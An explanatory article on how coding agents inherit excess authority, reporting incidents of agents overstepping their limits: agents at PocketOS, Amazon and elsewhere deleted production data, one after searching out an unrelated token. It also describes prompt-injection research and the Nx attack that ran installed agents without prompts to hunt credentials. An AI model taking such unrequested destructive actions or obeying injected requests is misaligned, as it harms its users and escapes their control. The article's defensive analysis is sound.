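# The authority given to coding agents through developer shells, pipeline cloud roles, repository write access and container sockets

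## How a coding agent comes to hold more authority than its task needs

A coding agent is a language model that edits files, runs commands and calls services in a loop until it has completed a software task. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are two well-known examples. The model only produces text. A program around it, called the harness, turns that text into actions, applies any permission rules, and returns the results to the model. Each action runs with the rights of the account and credentials available in the harness's environment.

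A grant is any credential, process right or connection that lets an agent do something. An agent's reach is everything its grants allow, directly or through other systems, whether or not the task requires it. An agent's reach usually exceeds what its task needs, for reasons that mostly have little to do with language models. Operating systems give programs many rights at once, and did so for decades before models began choosing commands.

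### What a failing test needs and what a shell holds

Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix a failing unit test, a short program that checks one piece of a larger program. The agent has to read the code in one repository (the project's files and their history), change some of it, and run the tests. It may also have to download a library.

The developer starts the agent from a shell, the program that accepts typed commands, on a work laptop. That shell usually holds a good deal more:

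- the home directory, with other projects, documents and settings
- SSH keys, the files with which the developer logs in to servers and uploads code
- a cloud profile, with stored credentials for the company's account at a provider such as Amazon
- a login to GitHub, the site where many teams keep their repositories
- access to Docker, which runs software in containers, packages that are partly isolated from the rest of the machine

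Developers hold their access rights because their work requires them. Gumbley and Ryan point out in *Coding Assistants Threaten the Software Supply Chain* that these rights also make a compromised assistant dangerous, because an attacker can move from the developer's laptop to the production systems the developer normally uses.

The surplus has a simple formal expression. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026), in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, define an agent's effective authority as a set of pairs, each an operation and a resource, that the agent can bring about directly or through a credential or tool server in its reach. Let R be that set and let N be the pairs that the task needs. The excess reach is the set difference

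E = R \ N,

which is everything in R that is not in N. For the failing test, N contains little beyond (read, this repository), (write, this repository) and (run, its tests). R also contains (read, SSH key), and therefore (log in, every server that accepts the key).

The number of pairs in E would be a poor measure of danger, because permission to read ten thousand holiday photographs adds ten thousand pairs, while permission to delete a production database adds only one.

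N also changes from task to task, which largely explains why R stays large. Parkinson and colleagues describe an assistant that connects to GitHub through an MCP server, a program that offers tools to agents in a standard form. If the developer logs in with a classic access token that has the broad "repo" scope, the agent gets roughly 40 tools, including 16 that can make changes, and can use them on any repository the developer can access. To summarise the open issues of one repository, it needs only two read-only tools. A narrower token would be enough for that task but would fail if the next task were to fix a broken build by changing code. The developer can issue a new token each time, approve each extension by hand, or grant everything once, which is the least work. Approval by hand may not restrict the agent much either. The same paper cites a vendor's report that users of its coding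 agent approved 93% of permission prompts, though that figure does not separate careless approvals from justified ones.

### Why every command runs as the developer

On Unix-like systems such as Linux and macOS, a new process normally runs under the same user account as the program that started it. It also receives that program's environment variables, named settings that often include API keys, unless the program removes them first. When the agent runs the failing test, the developer's shell has already started the harness, the harness starts the test runner, and the test runner loads the project's libraries. At every step, the operating system applies the rights of the developer's account. Without further restrictions, any library the test imports can read the developer's SSH key file.

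*Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) traces this coarseness to the access control list, the record attached to each file of who may use it. Processes come and go too quickly for anyone to keep them listed, so systems list user accounts instead and give all of an account's processes the same access. Miller and colleagues knew of no system using such lists that treated individual processes as separate subjects. Operating systems now offer sandboxes, which restrict what particular processes can read, write and contact, but someone has to switch them on.

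The same paper calls authority of this kind ambient, meaning that its user exercises it without selecting it. Miller and colleagues give the example of the Unix call that opens a file. The program names the file but presents no credential, and the request succeeds or fails. Cloud command-line tools often work similarly for an agent, because they look up the developer's stored profile automatically. An agent that issues a delete command never has to state which right it is using or for which task, so nothing prompts the system to check whether the right fits the task. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) makes the corresponding point that a valid credential may open a system without establishing which actions are authorised there.

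The standard answer to excess rights is the principle of least privilege, which Saltzer and Schroeder set out in 1975 in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. Under this principle, every program and user should work with the smallest set of privileges the job requires. This limits the damage from an accident and leaves fewer programs to examine when somebody suspects misuse. In the notation above, the reach R should equal N, with E empty.

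Excess rights become more dangerous when a program takes direction from somebody who does not hold them. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) gave this problem its name and describes a case at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Customers there ran a compiler and could name a file to receive its debugging output. The operators had also given the compiler permission to write files in its own directory, where it collected usage statistics. The billing records were in the same directory. A customer named the billing file as the destination for the debugging output. The operating system opened the file because the compiler had permission to write there, and the debugging text overwrote the billing records.

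Hardy concluded that the compiler ran with authority from two sources, its own licence and the rights of the person who invoked it, and could not specify which one a given write should use. Tymshare first added a system call for switching between the two, but soon found that some applications needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities. A capability is a reference that both identifies a file and carries the right to use it, so a customer with no right to the billing file has no capability for it to pass to the compiler. Ordinary Unix can approximate this. In *The Confused Deputy*, a set of UT Austin lecture slides, a small launcher with few rights opens the debugging file and passes only the open file to the compiler.

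Like Hardy's compiler, a coding agent holds one party's rights while it processes another party's input. The agent has a further weakness because it receives its user's request and a stranger's comment in one stream of text, whereas the compiler received the file name in a place meant for file names.

### What a GitHub workflow receives

Coding agents can run on a laptop, but many teams run them in GitHub Actions, GitHub's service for automatic building, testing and deployment. There, an agent's rights come from the repository and its settings.

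A workflow is an automation file in the repository. An event starts it, such as someone uploading code, opening a pull request (a proposed change that maintainers can review and accept), or opening an issue (a bug report or request). The workflow runs one or more jobs, each on a runner, the machine that executes the job's steps. GitHub provides a fresh virtual machine for each run, and teams can also supply their own runners. A step may call an action, a reusable component that someone else may have written.

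Before each job, GitHub issues a short-lived credential called GITHUB_TOKEN. It is an installation token, which carries an app's rights on a repository, and it covers only the repository that contains the workflow. It expires when the job finishes, and a job on GitHub's own runners can last at most six hours. The token is therefore narrower in scope and shorter-lived than the classic token in the earlier example, but it is still ambient within the job. According to an older edition of GitHub's documentation, an action can use the token even if the workflow never passes it along.

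Maintainers can also store secrets, such as API keys, for a workflow to use. Microsoft lists GITHUB_TOKEN, cloud credentials, package publishing tokens and third-party API keys among the things a runner may receive. A workflow can also request an OIDC token, a signed statement of which workflow is running, and exchange it for a cloud role. A job that only has to fix a unit test needs hardly any of this. Parkinson and colleagues cite a study that found 99.8% of 447,000 GitHub workflows over-privileged, although that figure does not show how much damage the excess permissions could have done.

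The event that triggers a job largely determines what access the job receives. Anyone can fork a public repository, change the code and open a pull request. GitHub normally runs these pull requests with a read-only token and no secrets, so that a stranger's code can't use full rights. The pull_request_target event is a deliberate exception. According to the reference page *Permissions for the GITHUB_TOKEN*, it grants read and write permission even when the pull request comes from a public fork.

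Because an issue contains no code to run, GitHub runs the workflow that the maintainers have already accepted, with the token permissions and secrets they assigned to it. Unless the workflow checks who opened the issue, a stranger can start it. This was reasonable for workflows that did something fixed, such as adding a label. But when a workflow passes the issue's text to an agent, the stranger can influence a process that runs with the repository's rights.

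Pipelines can also extend the authority of agents that run elsewhere. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (Goel, 2026) calls pipelines privilege amplifiers. Even an agent in a tightly restricted container can indirectly use a workflow's production credentials and deployment rights if it can write a script and start the workflow that runs that script.

### Four common grants

The table lists four grants that a coding agent commonly holds. The container socket in the last row is the local connection that programs use to send commands to a container daemon, the background service that starts and stops containers.

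| Grant | What the agent receives | How long it lasts | What it reaches directly | What it reaches through other systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's shell | The developer's account, environment variables and files | The session; stored keys and logins last until they expire or someone revokes them | Files and programs open to the account | Servers, cloud accounts and repositories that accept the stored credentials |
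| Cloud role from a build pipeline | Temporary cloud credentials | One limited session; a later run can obtain another | Cloud operations that the role permits | Data, machines and further roles that those operations open up |
| Repository write access | GITHUB_TOKEN, or a token that belongs to a person or an app | GITHUB_TOKEN lasts until the job ends; other tokens follow their own expiry dates | Code, and often issues and pull requests | Workflows that run the changed code, and people who install the result |
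| Container socket | A connection to the container daemon | As long as the process can reach the socket | Containers and images that the daemon manages | Usually the whole host machine, because the daemon normally runs with root (administrator) rights |

One grant can also lead to another. A developer's shell often holds a login that can write to a repository. A change in the repository can alter what a workflow runs, and the workflow may be able to obtain a cloud role. Unless a review rule or a narrower permission blocks it, an agent that started with a failing test on a laptop can reach production, even though no single person decided to give it that access.

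### How excess reach becomes harm

An agent may make a mistake. Goel's threat model treats agents as "benign but fallible", meaning that they try to do what the user asked but sometimes misjudge what that was. To see how readily this happens, Goel built a small agent on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 with tools for reading files, writing files, running shell commands, making web requests and starting a pipeline. In one scenario the file tools were enough for the task, but without any safeguards the agent still used the shell in 40% of runs. Using a shell where a file tool would do may cause no harm, but it lets a wrong guess about a path or an environment affect anything the account can access.

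The agent may also get the wrong idea from someone else through prompt injection, in which text that the agent reads works on the model as if it were an instruction from the user. Willison (2025), who coined the term, explains in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that models follow instructions in whatever content reaches them and cannot reliably rank those instructions by where they came from. An agent working on the failing test could find such text in a code comment, an error message or a library's documentation. Goel's agent followed injected instructions from repository files in 90% of baseline runs. The two remaining scenarios, which involved secrets in environment variables and pipeline scripts that sent secrets out, went wrong every time.

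Goel ran each scenario only ten times per phase and designed the tasks around the risks under study, so the percentages show that a working agent can fail in these ways but are weak evidence of how often agents fail in ordinary use. Goel also reports that light defences, such as restricting the list of tools and removing secrets from the environment, substantially reduced unsafe behaviour in the same setup.

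Newer systems have done much better on injection. In August 2026 Willison discussed an evaluation that Anthropic had commissioned from an outside company, Trajectory Labs, using 72 scenarios withheld from Anthropic. None of 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in Claude Code's auto mode, in which the harness screens actions instead of constantly asking the user for approval. If the attempts were independent, this result would put the true success rate below about 0.4% with 95% confidence. However, they may not be independent, because they came from only 72 scenarios, and a real attacker could try others. Willison welcomed the result and asked for more independent confirmation.

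Willison's remaining worry involves code other than the agent. He imagines a malicious package whose instructions tell the agent to fetch some model files with a helper program before it runs the tests. The helper is also malicious and sends out all the data it can find. Downloading files before a test run is ordinary, and Willison could not see how any version of auto mode would catch the theft. Malicious code may not even need the agent's help, since a library that the developer installed last month runs under the same account whenever the test suite loads it. Hardy remarked in 1988 that a user who runs a program yields his authority to it, which is what a Trojan horse relies on.

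The cause affects which defences are worth having. A more careful model makes fewer mistakes and resists more injected text, but it cannot stop a library from reading an SSH key during tests. Keeping the key where neither the agent nor the code it runs can read it protects the key in all these cases, though this is somewhat inconvenient when a later task needs it.

### Rules about which powers to combine

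Limiting an agent's access to exactly what each task needs is laborious. Two widely cited rules set the more modest goal of avoiding combinations of powers that let an injected instruction do serious damage.

Willison's "lethal trifecta" consists of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. An agent with all three can read an attacker's text, collect the private data and send it out. His example is GitHub's own MCP server, which at the time could read public issues filed by an attacker, open private repositories, and publish their contents through a pull request. Willison advises people who assemble their own tools to avoid the combination entirely. He distrusts products that claim to detect 95% of attacks, since an attacker can keep trying until one gets through.

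Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on the trifecta. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of the following properties within a session:

- it can process untrustworthy inputs
- it can access sensitive systems or private data
- it can change state or communicate externally

An agent that needs all of these properties should not work autonomously, and a person or another reliable check has to validate its actions. The last property is broader than Willison's because it includes changing state, such as deleting files or altering a server, even if no data leaves. Microsoft recommends the same limit for workflows that run agents on issues and pull requests.

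The agent with the failing test already has private data and an open network connection through the developer's shell, so it breaks the rule as soon as it reads text from a stranger. In Meta's coding example, the agent can still access and change production systems, but a filter limits what it reads according to who wrote it. Such filtering is hard to reconcile with open-source work, where dependencies and bug reports routinely come from strangers. An open-source developer would do better to run the agent in an environment that holds no credentials worth stealing.

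Meta says its rule supplements least privilege and does not solve problems such as agent mistakes and excessive privileges. An agent that reads only trusted code complies with the rule even if it has full rights over production, and it can still delete the wrong database.

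## Agents that destroyed production systems with inherited credentials

On 24 April 2026 a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company whose software car rental firms use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. The agent was doing a routine job, with no attacker involved, and used a credential that happened to be on the developer's machine.

### How PocketOS lost its database

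The fullest account is *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, which Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, posted on X the next day. The agent, built into the code editor Cursor, was running on Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's flagship model. It was working in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system used to test changes before release, when it ran into a credential mismatch. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, but it tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at PocketOS's hosting company, Railway.

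The agent needed a token to delete a volume through Railway's API. It searched for one and found it in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove custom domains for PocketOS's services, but it was valid for every operation in the API. The agent sent a single deletion request, and Railway's system deleted the volume, which held production data, along with its attached backups. According to Crane, the deletion took nine seconds.

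The next day, a Saturday, rental firms had no record of the customers arriving to collect cars. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

### Four weaknesses behind one deletion

Railway's account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, agrees with Crane's on the sequence of events. Together, the two accounts describe four separate weaknesses: a secret that the agent could read, a token with far too much authority, a deletion request that took effect immediately, and backups that were deleted with the data. If any one of these had been absent, PocketOS would probably have kept its data or recovered it quickly.

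The agent could read the token because the developer's account could. The staging task did not need the token, so storing it elsewhere would not have hindered the task. Railway now recommends that agents connect through its MCP server, where the user logs in through a browser and chooses which projects the agent may manage. The resulting tokens are short-lived and are not stored on disk. An agent can still use a legitimate tool on the wrong target, so Abdelwahab goes too far in claiming that an agent cannot go rogue there because it has only a fixed set of tools.

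Crane and Railway disagree about whether customers could limit a token's scope. Crane wrote that Railway offered no scoped tokens and that every token was "effectively root". According to Abdelwahab, customers could already limit a token to one workspace or to one project, and within a project to one environment. The PocketOS token covered the whole account. Abdelwahab concedes that the page for creating tokens did not make the right choice obvious, and that the easiest option gave more access than the work required.

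Both descriptions are partly right. Narrower tokens existed, but the limits Abdelwahab lists for them restrict which resources a token can reach, not which operations it can perform on them. A token restricted to staging would have protected the production volume. But a token for managing the production services' domains would have had to work in production, and nothing in his description suggests that it could not have deleted a volume there. Only OAuth, Railway's login method for outside applications, has what he calls granular permissions.

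Railway gave customers 48 hours to undo a volume deletion made in the web dashboard, but deletions made through the API took effect immediately. On 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, another customer used the API to delete one of two conflicting volumes and picked the one with the production data. The customer does not mention an agent in the support thread, *Postgress volume lost* (antjanlaban, 2026). A Railway employee replied that the deletion was permanent and that the API bypassed the 48-hour safeguard.

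Railway closed this gap within days of the PocketOS incident. Its *Changelog #0288* (2026), dated 1 May, announced that deletions through the API would also wait 48 hours. The change seems to have taken effect, because in a later support thread, *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, a customer named meirelon kept repeating a deletion that Railway had already queued. The success message had not mentioned the waiting period.

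Crane had asked instead for a confirmation that an agent cannot complete by itself, such as an approval by text message or email. This can prevent a deletion, but only if the person reads it carefully, while a delay accepts the deletion request and relies on somebody noticing in time. PocketOS's customers noticed within a day, but a company might not miss a rarely used archive within 48 hours.

Crane complained that Railway stored the backups in the same volume as the data. Abdelwahab describes this more mildly, saying that the deletion cascaded to the backups and made them look unavailable in the dashboard. Railway now delays the deletion of backups too, but its documentation page *Backups* lists as a known limitation that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. Customers therefore still have good reason to keep a copy with another provider, under a credential that the agent cannot reach.

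### What a rule in the prompt could have changed

Crane had written safety rules into the project's configuration, and Cursor had given the agent its own. One of these rules, as the agent later quoted it, forbade destructive git commands unless the user asked for them. Deleting a cloud volume is not a git command, though the agent may have broken the spirit of the rule. The case is therefore weak evidence about whether a rule that covered the deletion would have worked. An instruction never to use credentials that the user had not supplied might have stopped the agent at the mismatch.

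An instruction to the model could not have narrowed the token's permissions, made the file containing it unreadable, delayed the deletion at Railway or moved the backups elsewhere. At best, an instruction makes the agent less likely to use what it finds. Crane reached much the same conclusion, calling such prompts "advisory, not enforcing" and asking for limits in the API and the token system.

After the deletion, Crane asked the agent why it had done it. The agent listed the rules it had broken and said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging. Crane published this reply as a written confession, but it is better read as text the model generated afterwards in response to a reproachful question and the session record. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* makes a similar point and adds that earlier studies found agents can be sycophantic. A model can explain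 its actions fluently even when the explanation doesn't match what led to them.

Parts of the statement can be checked. A log of the session would show whether the agent opened Railway's documentation before it sent the request, but not whether it "guessed" in any sense that explains what it did. Abdelwahab's explanation, that the agent judged deletion to be a reasonable step towards fixing something unrelated, is also an inference from its behaviour. None of the four weaknesses depends on knowing the agent's reasons.

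### Whether PocketOS got its data back

Accounts of the recovery conflict because many people read only Crane's first post. When he wrote it, PocketOS was running on a three-month-old backup, and Railway had been unable to say for more than 30 hours whether it could recover anything newer. Crane announced in a later post, dated 27 April, that Railway had recovered the data (reproduced in Tom's Hardware, *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database*, 2026). Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, quotes him as saying that Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, restored it within 30 minutes of finding out. Cooper confirmed this, and Abdelwahab wrote that the customer was running again with all its data.

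PocketOS used the three-month-old backup as a stopgap until Railway recovered the recent data, which took 30 minutes once Crane and Cooper were in contact. By then, PocketOS had been without its recent records for more than a day.

Railway could do this partly because it keeps "disaster backups" at another site, even for customers who have not set up their own. Other customers cannot count on the same recovery. One asked for it after a command inside the database destroyed the tables but left the volume intact. According to the answer marked as the solution in that thread, docrocket-mad's *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, Railway's safeguards cover the deletion of a volume and cannot undo individual database commands. An agent that had found a database password instead of a Railway token could have destroyed the same records with less chance of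 recovery.

### Amazon's dispute over Kiro

Unlike the PocketOS agent, which had to search for its credential, an agent at Amazon apparently worked with permissions that its user already held. In February 2026 the *Financial Times* reported on an interruption of AWS Cost Explorer, which Amazon's cloud customers use to track their spending. The interruption lasted 13 hours in mid-December 2025, according to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*, which summarises the report. The newspaper relied on four unnamed people familiar with the matter because Amazon had kept its own analysis internal.

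PC Gamer's *Reports claim an AWS outage last year was caused by an AI* relays an account in which engineers let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes without oversight, and the agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment". A senior employee said there had been at least two such outages and called them small but "entirely foreseeable".

Amazon replied the day after the report, blaming the interruption on user error, "not AI". It said the cause was a role with misconfigured access controls, and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual action. It also said the interruption affected one service in one of its 39 regions and led to no customer inquiries. Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". According to The Decoder, it had earlier said that the second incident did not affect a customer-facing AWS service, which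 does not rule out an incident elsewhere in the company.

In its reply, Amazon neither denies that Kiro was in use nor addresses the claim that the agent deleted the environment. In another statement, quoted by Gizmodo, the company called it a "coincidence that AI tools were involved", which concedes that they were. The Stack quotes Amazon's explanation that an engineer was using a role with broader permissions than expected. This supports the view that Kiro acted with the engineer's permissions, although no published record shows exactly which credentials it used or which commands it ran.

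The two accounts are compatible if both are accurate. An agent can destroy an environment only if it attempts the deletion and its role permits it. With a narrower role, the request would have failed with an error, and Cost Explorer would also have stayed up if the agent had chosen more carefully. Amazon is right that the permissions were a cause, but that does not rule out the agent's behaviour as another.

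The word "coincidence" implies the stronger claim that an agent is no more likely than an engineer or an ordinary script to attempt something destructive with an overly broad role. There is some reason to doubt this, because a script performs the operations its author wrote, while an agent given a general instruction to fix a fault chooses its own and may choose one its user never considered. Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but it published no rates. The newspaper's sources described two incidents without saying how many changes Kiro had made safely. Both accounts are also harder to trust because Amazon sells Kiro and the sources are anonymous.

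Amazon responded with several safeguards, including mandatory peer review for access to production. Having a second person review access through an engineer's role would help against mistakes by engineers as well as agents. The Stack notes that Amazon did not specify who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers access by an agent.

### When the user hands over the production tool

Alexey Grigorev, who runs the DataTalks.Club data courses, lost a production database in early 2026 after giving Claude Code the tool that managed his production systems. No stray token or unexpected role was involved. He describes the incident in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More* (alexeyondata).

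Grigorev wanted to move the website of another project, AI Shipping Labs, to Amazon's cloud. He managed his existing systems there with Terraform, a program that creates, changes and deletes cloud resources to match a written description. He decided to let the new site share the course platform's infrastructure. Claude had advised against this, according to Tom's Hardware's *Claude Code deletes developers' production setup, including its database and snapshots*.

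Terraform normally prints a plan of what it will create, change and delete, which a person can review before Terraform applies it. Grigorev says he let Claude Code run both steps instead of reviewing the plan himself, in a passage quoted in the discussion *I dropped our production database and now pay 10% more for AWS* (dsr12, 2026). The agent ran a Terraform command that took down the network, the services and the database, which held two and a half years of homework, projects and leaderboards. The automated snapshots were also deleted. According to Fortune (2026), the deletion stemmed from a small setup mistake on a new laptop, which left the automation unable to tell the real systems from duplicates that it could safely remove. Amazon's support staff later helped Grigorev restore the data.

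Several of the remedies from the PocketOS case, such as removing secrets from the agent's files and banning credentials the user had not supplied, would not have helped here because Grigorev wanted the agent to use this access. The agent needed some of it, since it could not build a website in Amazon's cloud without permission to create resources there. But the same Terraform setup could also delete the course platform, and the agent did not need that access. Putting the new site in a separate cloud account, with credentials valid only there, would have removed the unneeded access and still let the agent run Terraform freely.

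Grigorev draws a similar lesson in Rootly's interview *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, which presents him as favouring access boundaries over trying to block every dangerous command. He also takes responsibility for the failure and mentions that he teaches Terraform, but his expertise did not protect the database because he had given up the step where he would have used it.

### Later cases in 2026

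Crane had argued that nobody could tell him to use a better model, since he was already using the best one on sale. Anthropic has since released stronger models, and reports of the same kind of mistake have continued, though some have little evidence behind them. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, reported in July that Claude Opus 5 had mistaken a production database for a test one and destroyed it, and that backups saved only part of the data. This claim has a single source and, even if accurate, doesn't show how often the newer model makes such mistakes.

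*Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* (Madden, 2026), published the same day, attributes such failures to tools rather than agents. Madden works for Prisma, which makes database software and has tried several remedies in its own product. An older version offered to reset the whole database when its structure no longer matched the developer's files, and a single keystroke accepted the offer. Prisma first removed the offer, then made the tool block its most destructive commands when it detects an agent, until a person consents. The company now considers that insufficient and promotes a new version that is supposed to make the catastrophic action impossible to start. Prisma has an interest in selling that version, but the difficulty is real, because a tool that blocks commands from agents has to recognise them first and cannot control an agent that connects to the database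 by other means.

Infobae's *Un agente de IA de Claude borra miles de archivos en segundos* (2026) retells a developer's Reddit post, the only source for an October 2026 case that involved no cloud credential. The developer had given Claude Code eleven repair tasks on tools for analysing historical stock-options data. Ten went well. The last was to rebuild a test folder that was supposed to hold copies, so that changes would not affect the originals. But it contained 614 Windows junctions, which look like ordinary folders but link to other locations on the computer, in this case the developer's working files. When the agent emptied the test folder, the deletion followed the links and removed 48,218 working files in 103 seconds, along with about 7,300 files that were meant to be deleted.

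The deletion also damaged the local git repository. Its index still listed thousands of file names, but some of their stored contents were gone, and the developer had no remote copy to restore them from. The agent needed only the developer's ordinary right to delete files. A sandbox that checked where each link led could have confined the agent to the test folder. A rule that checked only the path in the command would have allowed the deletion, because every path began inside the folder the developer had asked the agent to clear.

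## Malicious packages and repositories that used the rights of a developer's shell

A coding agent runs under the same account as every other program the developer starts, and an attacker may have written one of those programs. In August 2025, attackers published tampered versions of Nx, a JavaScript build tool that developers install about six million times a week. The tampered versions stole credentials from the machines they ran on, and started any coding agents they found there to help find the credentials.

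### How the attackers reached developers through Nx

Developers install Nx from npm, the main public registry of JavaScript packages. The Nx team published new versions with an npm token that its release workflow could read. *S1ngularity*, the team's post-mortem by Strumpflohner, traces the theft of that token to a different workflow, which checked pull request titles. That workflow ran on pull_request_target, the event that grants full rights even when a stranger opens the pull request, and a flaw let text in a title run as a command. The attackers used the flaw to take the job's GitHub token, which had write access because the repository still had an old default setting. They then used the GitHub token to start the release workflow on altered code, which sent them the npm token.

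Strumpflohner says the malicious versions were available for four hours, while Kurmi (2025), writing for the security company StepSecurity, counted just over five. The Nx advisory, as reproduced by the vulnerability database OSV, gives separate times for different packages. Several were available for 4 hours and 12 minutes, and two less prominent ones for almost twelve hours. According to the timeline in Safety's *Attack on NPM targets developers using Nx Build Ecosystem*, the Nx team discovered that its own editor extension had installed the malicious versions automatically, so some developers had not chosen to install an update.

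Each package contained a script that npm ran under the developer's account during installation. The script copied the environment variables and the developer's GitHub and npm tokens, then uploaded them to a new public repository in the developer's own GitHub account. *s1ngularity's Aftermath*, an analysis by the cloud security company Wiz, notes that the upload happened only where GitHub's command-line tool was present and could create that repository. The attackers therefore stole the developer's GitHub login and also used it to upload the other stolen data.

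More than 1,700 users had secrets exposed this way. GitHub took the repositories down, but this did not cancel the leaked tokens. Wiz found almost 90% of the leaked GitHub tokens still valid more than 24 hours later. On 28 August the attackers began using these tokens to make victims' private repositories public. GitGuardian (2025), a company that searches for leaked credentials, found 82,901 secrets in those repositories, of which 11,168 were valid, about ten times the number of valid secrets in the first leak. An intruder also used a token stolen through Nx to get into a company's cloud environment.

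### How often the agents helped

The script looked for the command-line versions of Claude, Gemini and Amazon Q. It started any it found with the permission prompts switched off and asked for a list of files that might hold secrets. Socket's *Nx npm Packages Compromised in Supply Chain Attack Weaponizing AI CLI Tools* describes how the script, rather than the agents, then read the listed files and uploaded their contents.

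Wiz and GitGuardian both examined the leaked data, with somewhat different results.

| Measure | Wiz | GitGuardian |
|---|---|---|
| Data examined | Over 1,000 of the affected users | 1,079 repositories containing secrets |
| Distinct secrets in the first leak | Over 2,000 | 2,349 |
| Victims with at least one agent installed | About 50% | 33% |
| Result of the agents' search | Data taken in under a quarter of cases | File list written on 95 of 366 targeted systems |
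| Private repositories later made public | Over 6,700 | 10,767 |

Wiz's breakdown shows that refusals account for only part of the failures, although GitGuardian suggests that many agents refused, and some said that the request looked like credential theft. Claude rejected almost a quarter of the requests, and Gemini fewer. Other attempts failed because the user had run out of credit, had never finished setting up the agent or had not yet approved the no-prompt mode. Almost a quarter of the Gemini attempts failed because the tool could only look inside the current workspace by default.

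Even completed searches often gave the attacker nothing useful. In many, the agent looked only in Nx's own folder and listed the same 14 or 15 harmless files. Wiz found fewer than 100 distinct valid secrets across more than 20,000 uploaded files. Most of the secrets were for AI services and cloud platforms.

The attackers changed their request between versions, and the agents refused more often when the attackers presented the search as an authorised security test. These figures describe the models of August 2025. A newer model might refuse more of these requests, but might also search more competently when it accepts one.

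### Whether the agents widened the attackers' reach

The script ran under the same account as the agents, so starting an agent did not give the attackers access to any local files that the script couldn't already open. Gemini had less access than the script because it was limited to its workspace and the script was not. An agent connected to a remote service might have given the attackers additional access, but they asked only about local files.

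Using the installed agents mainly saved the attackers work. Credential-stealing malware normally has to include its own list of places to search, and Docker describes the agents as an easier route to secrets already within the developer's reach. The approach may also have helped the attackers avoid detection. Semgrep's *NX Compromised to Steal Wallets and Credentials* argues that moving the search instructions into a prompt leaves less code that a malware scanner would recognise. Wiz agrees that this could help, but points out that every additional dependency gave the malware another way to fail.

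According to Wiz's figures, the agents' files held less than 5% of the secrets in the first leak. An ordinary file search might have found many of those secrets too. A developer with no agent installed would still have lost the GitHub token, the npm token and every key in the environment.

Permission prompts could not have protected the developer, because a program running as the developer can start the agent with the prompts switched off. The attack differed from the usual prompt injection because the malicious request arrived where the user's own request normally goes. Training a model to distrust instructions in files and web pages would therefore not have helped it notice that something was wrong. The model could only judge the request by its content, and some models did.

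The Nx team replaced its stored npm token with trusted publishing, in which npm accepts an OIDC token from the approved workflow. It also now requires a person to approve each release with a second factor. These changes protect the release process but not the credentials on a developer's laptop. Strumpflohner separately advises people not to keep tokens in plain text there.

Later malware changed the agent's settings instead of running it once. Help Net Security's *Self-spreading npm malware targets developers in new supply chain attack* (2026) reports a campaign, found by Socket in February, that used 19 packages with names resembling those of popular tools, including Claude Code. Besides stealing credentials directly, the malware added a malicious MCP server to the configuration of Claude Code, Cursor and other assistants. The server gave the assistants hidden instructions to read sensitive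 files and send them out. The added server again gave the attackers no new rights on the day of infection, but it could expose secrets the developer added later.

### How a repository's configuration became a grant in Amazon Q

A configuration file can also give an attacker access to a machine that has never run a malicious program. In April 2026 Wiz reported such a flaw, now listed as CVE-2026-12957, in the Amazon Q Developer extension for the VS Code editor. Wiz's *MCP Auto-Execution* describes how the extension looked in an opened project for a file listing MCP servers and started those servers. An MCP server on the developer's machine is an ordinary program, so the file effectively contained commands to run.

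Those programs inherited the developer's whole environment, which usually includes live credentials if the developer works with Amazon's cloud. In a test, Wiz used a repository to start a command that identified the developer's active cloud session and sent the result to another server. An attacker's next steps would depend on the developer's cloud permissions. The extension started the command before anyone had asked the assistant to do anything with the project, so the model was not involved.

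The author of a malicious file needs only to have permission to change a repository, or to persuade someone to download it. Once a tool runs the commands in the file, its author controls a process that has the developer's rights. Like Hardy's compiler, the tool follows a stranger's instructions as if the stranger were entitled to give them.

Amazon released a fix on 12 May, and the flaw became public in June. CIRCL's vulnerability database entry, *CVE-2026-12957*, records no known exploitation. AWS advises customers to install a slightly later version, which also adds a missing check on symbolic links (files that point to other locations). Without that check, a project could write files outside its own folder (The Hacker News, 2026). The Windows junctions in the October 2026 deletion accidentally caused a similar problem.

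### What a trust prompt changes

AWS and Wiz disagree about how much protection developers had before the fix. AWS's *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (2026) states that the attack worked only if the user trusted the workspace when prompted. VS Code can show this prompt when someone opens an unfamiliar folder, and it restricts some features if they decline. Wiz writes that Amazon Q started the servers without prompting the developer or checking whether they had trusted the folder.

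The Hacker News attributes the difference to framing, since there was no separate question about the MCP servers. That does not fully explain the difference, because Wiz says the folder check was missing too. Running the old version in an untrusted folder would show who is right.

Even on AWS's account, the prompt offered limited protection. It covers a whole project, often before the developer has read any of it, and refusing means working without features the developer probably wants. Since the fix, Amazon Q shows the command that an unfamiliar MCP server would run and lets the developer reject it. This is better because the developer can judge a particular command, but a command with an innocent name may still start a harmful script elsewhere in the repository.

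Approval also does not reduce the rights a server inherits from the developer. Neither company mentions any change to the environment passed to an approved server, although Wiz recommends giving such processes only the variables they need. A database tool started that way would inherit no cloud credentials that it could steal, even if the developer had approved it by mistake.

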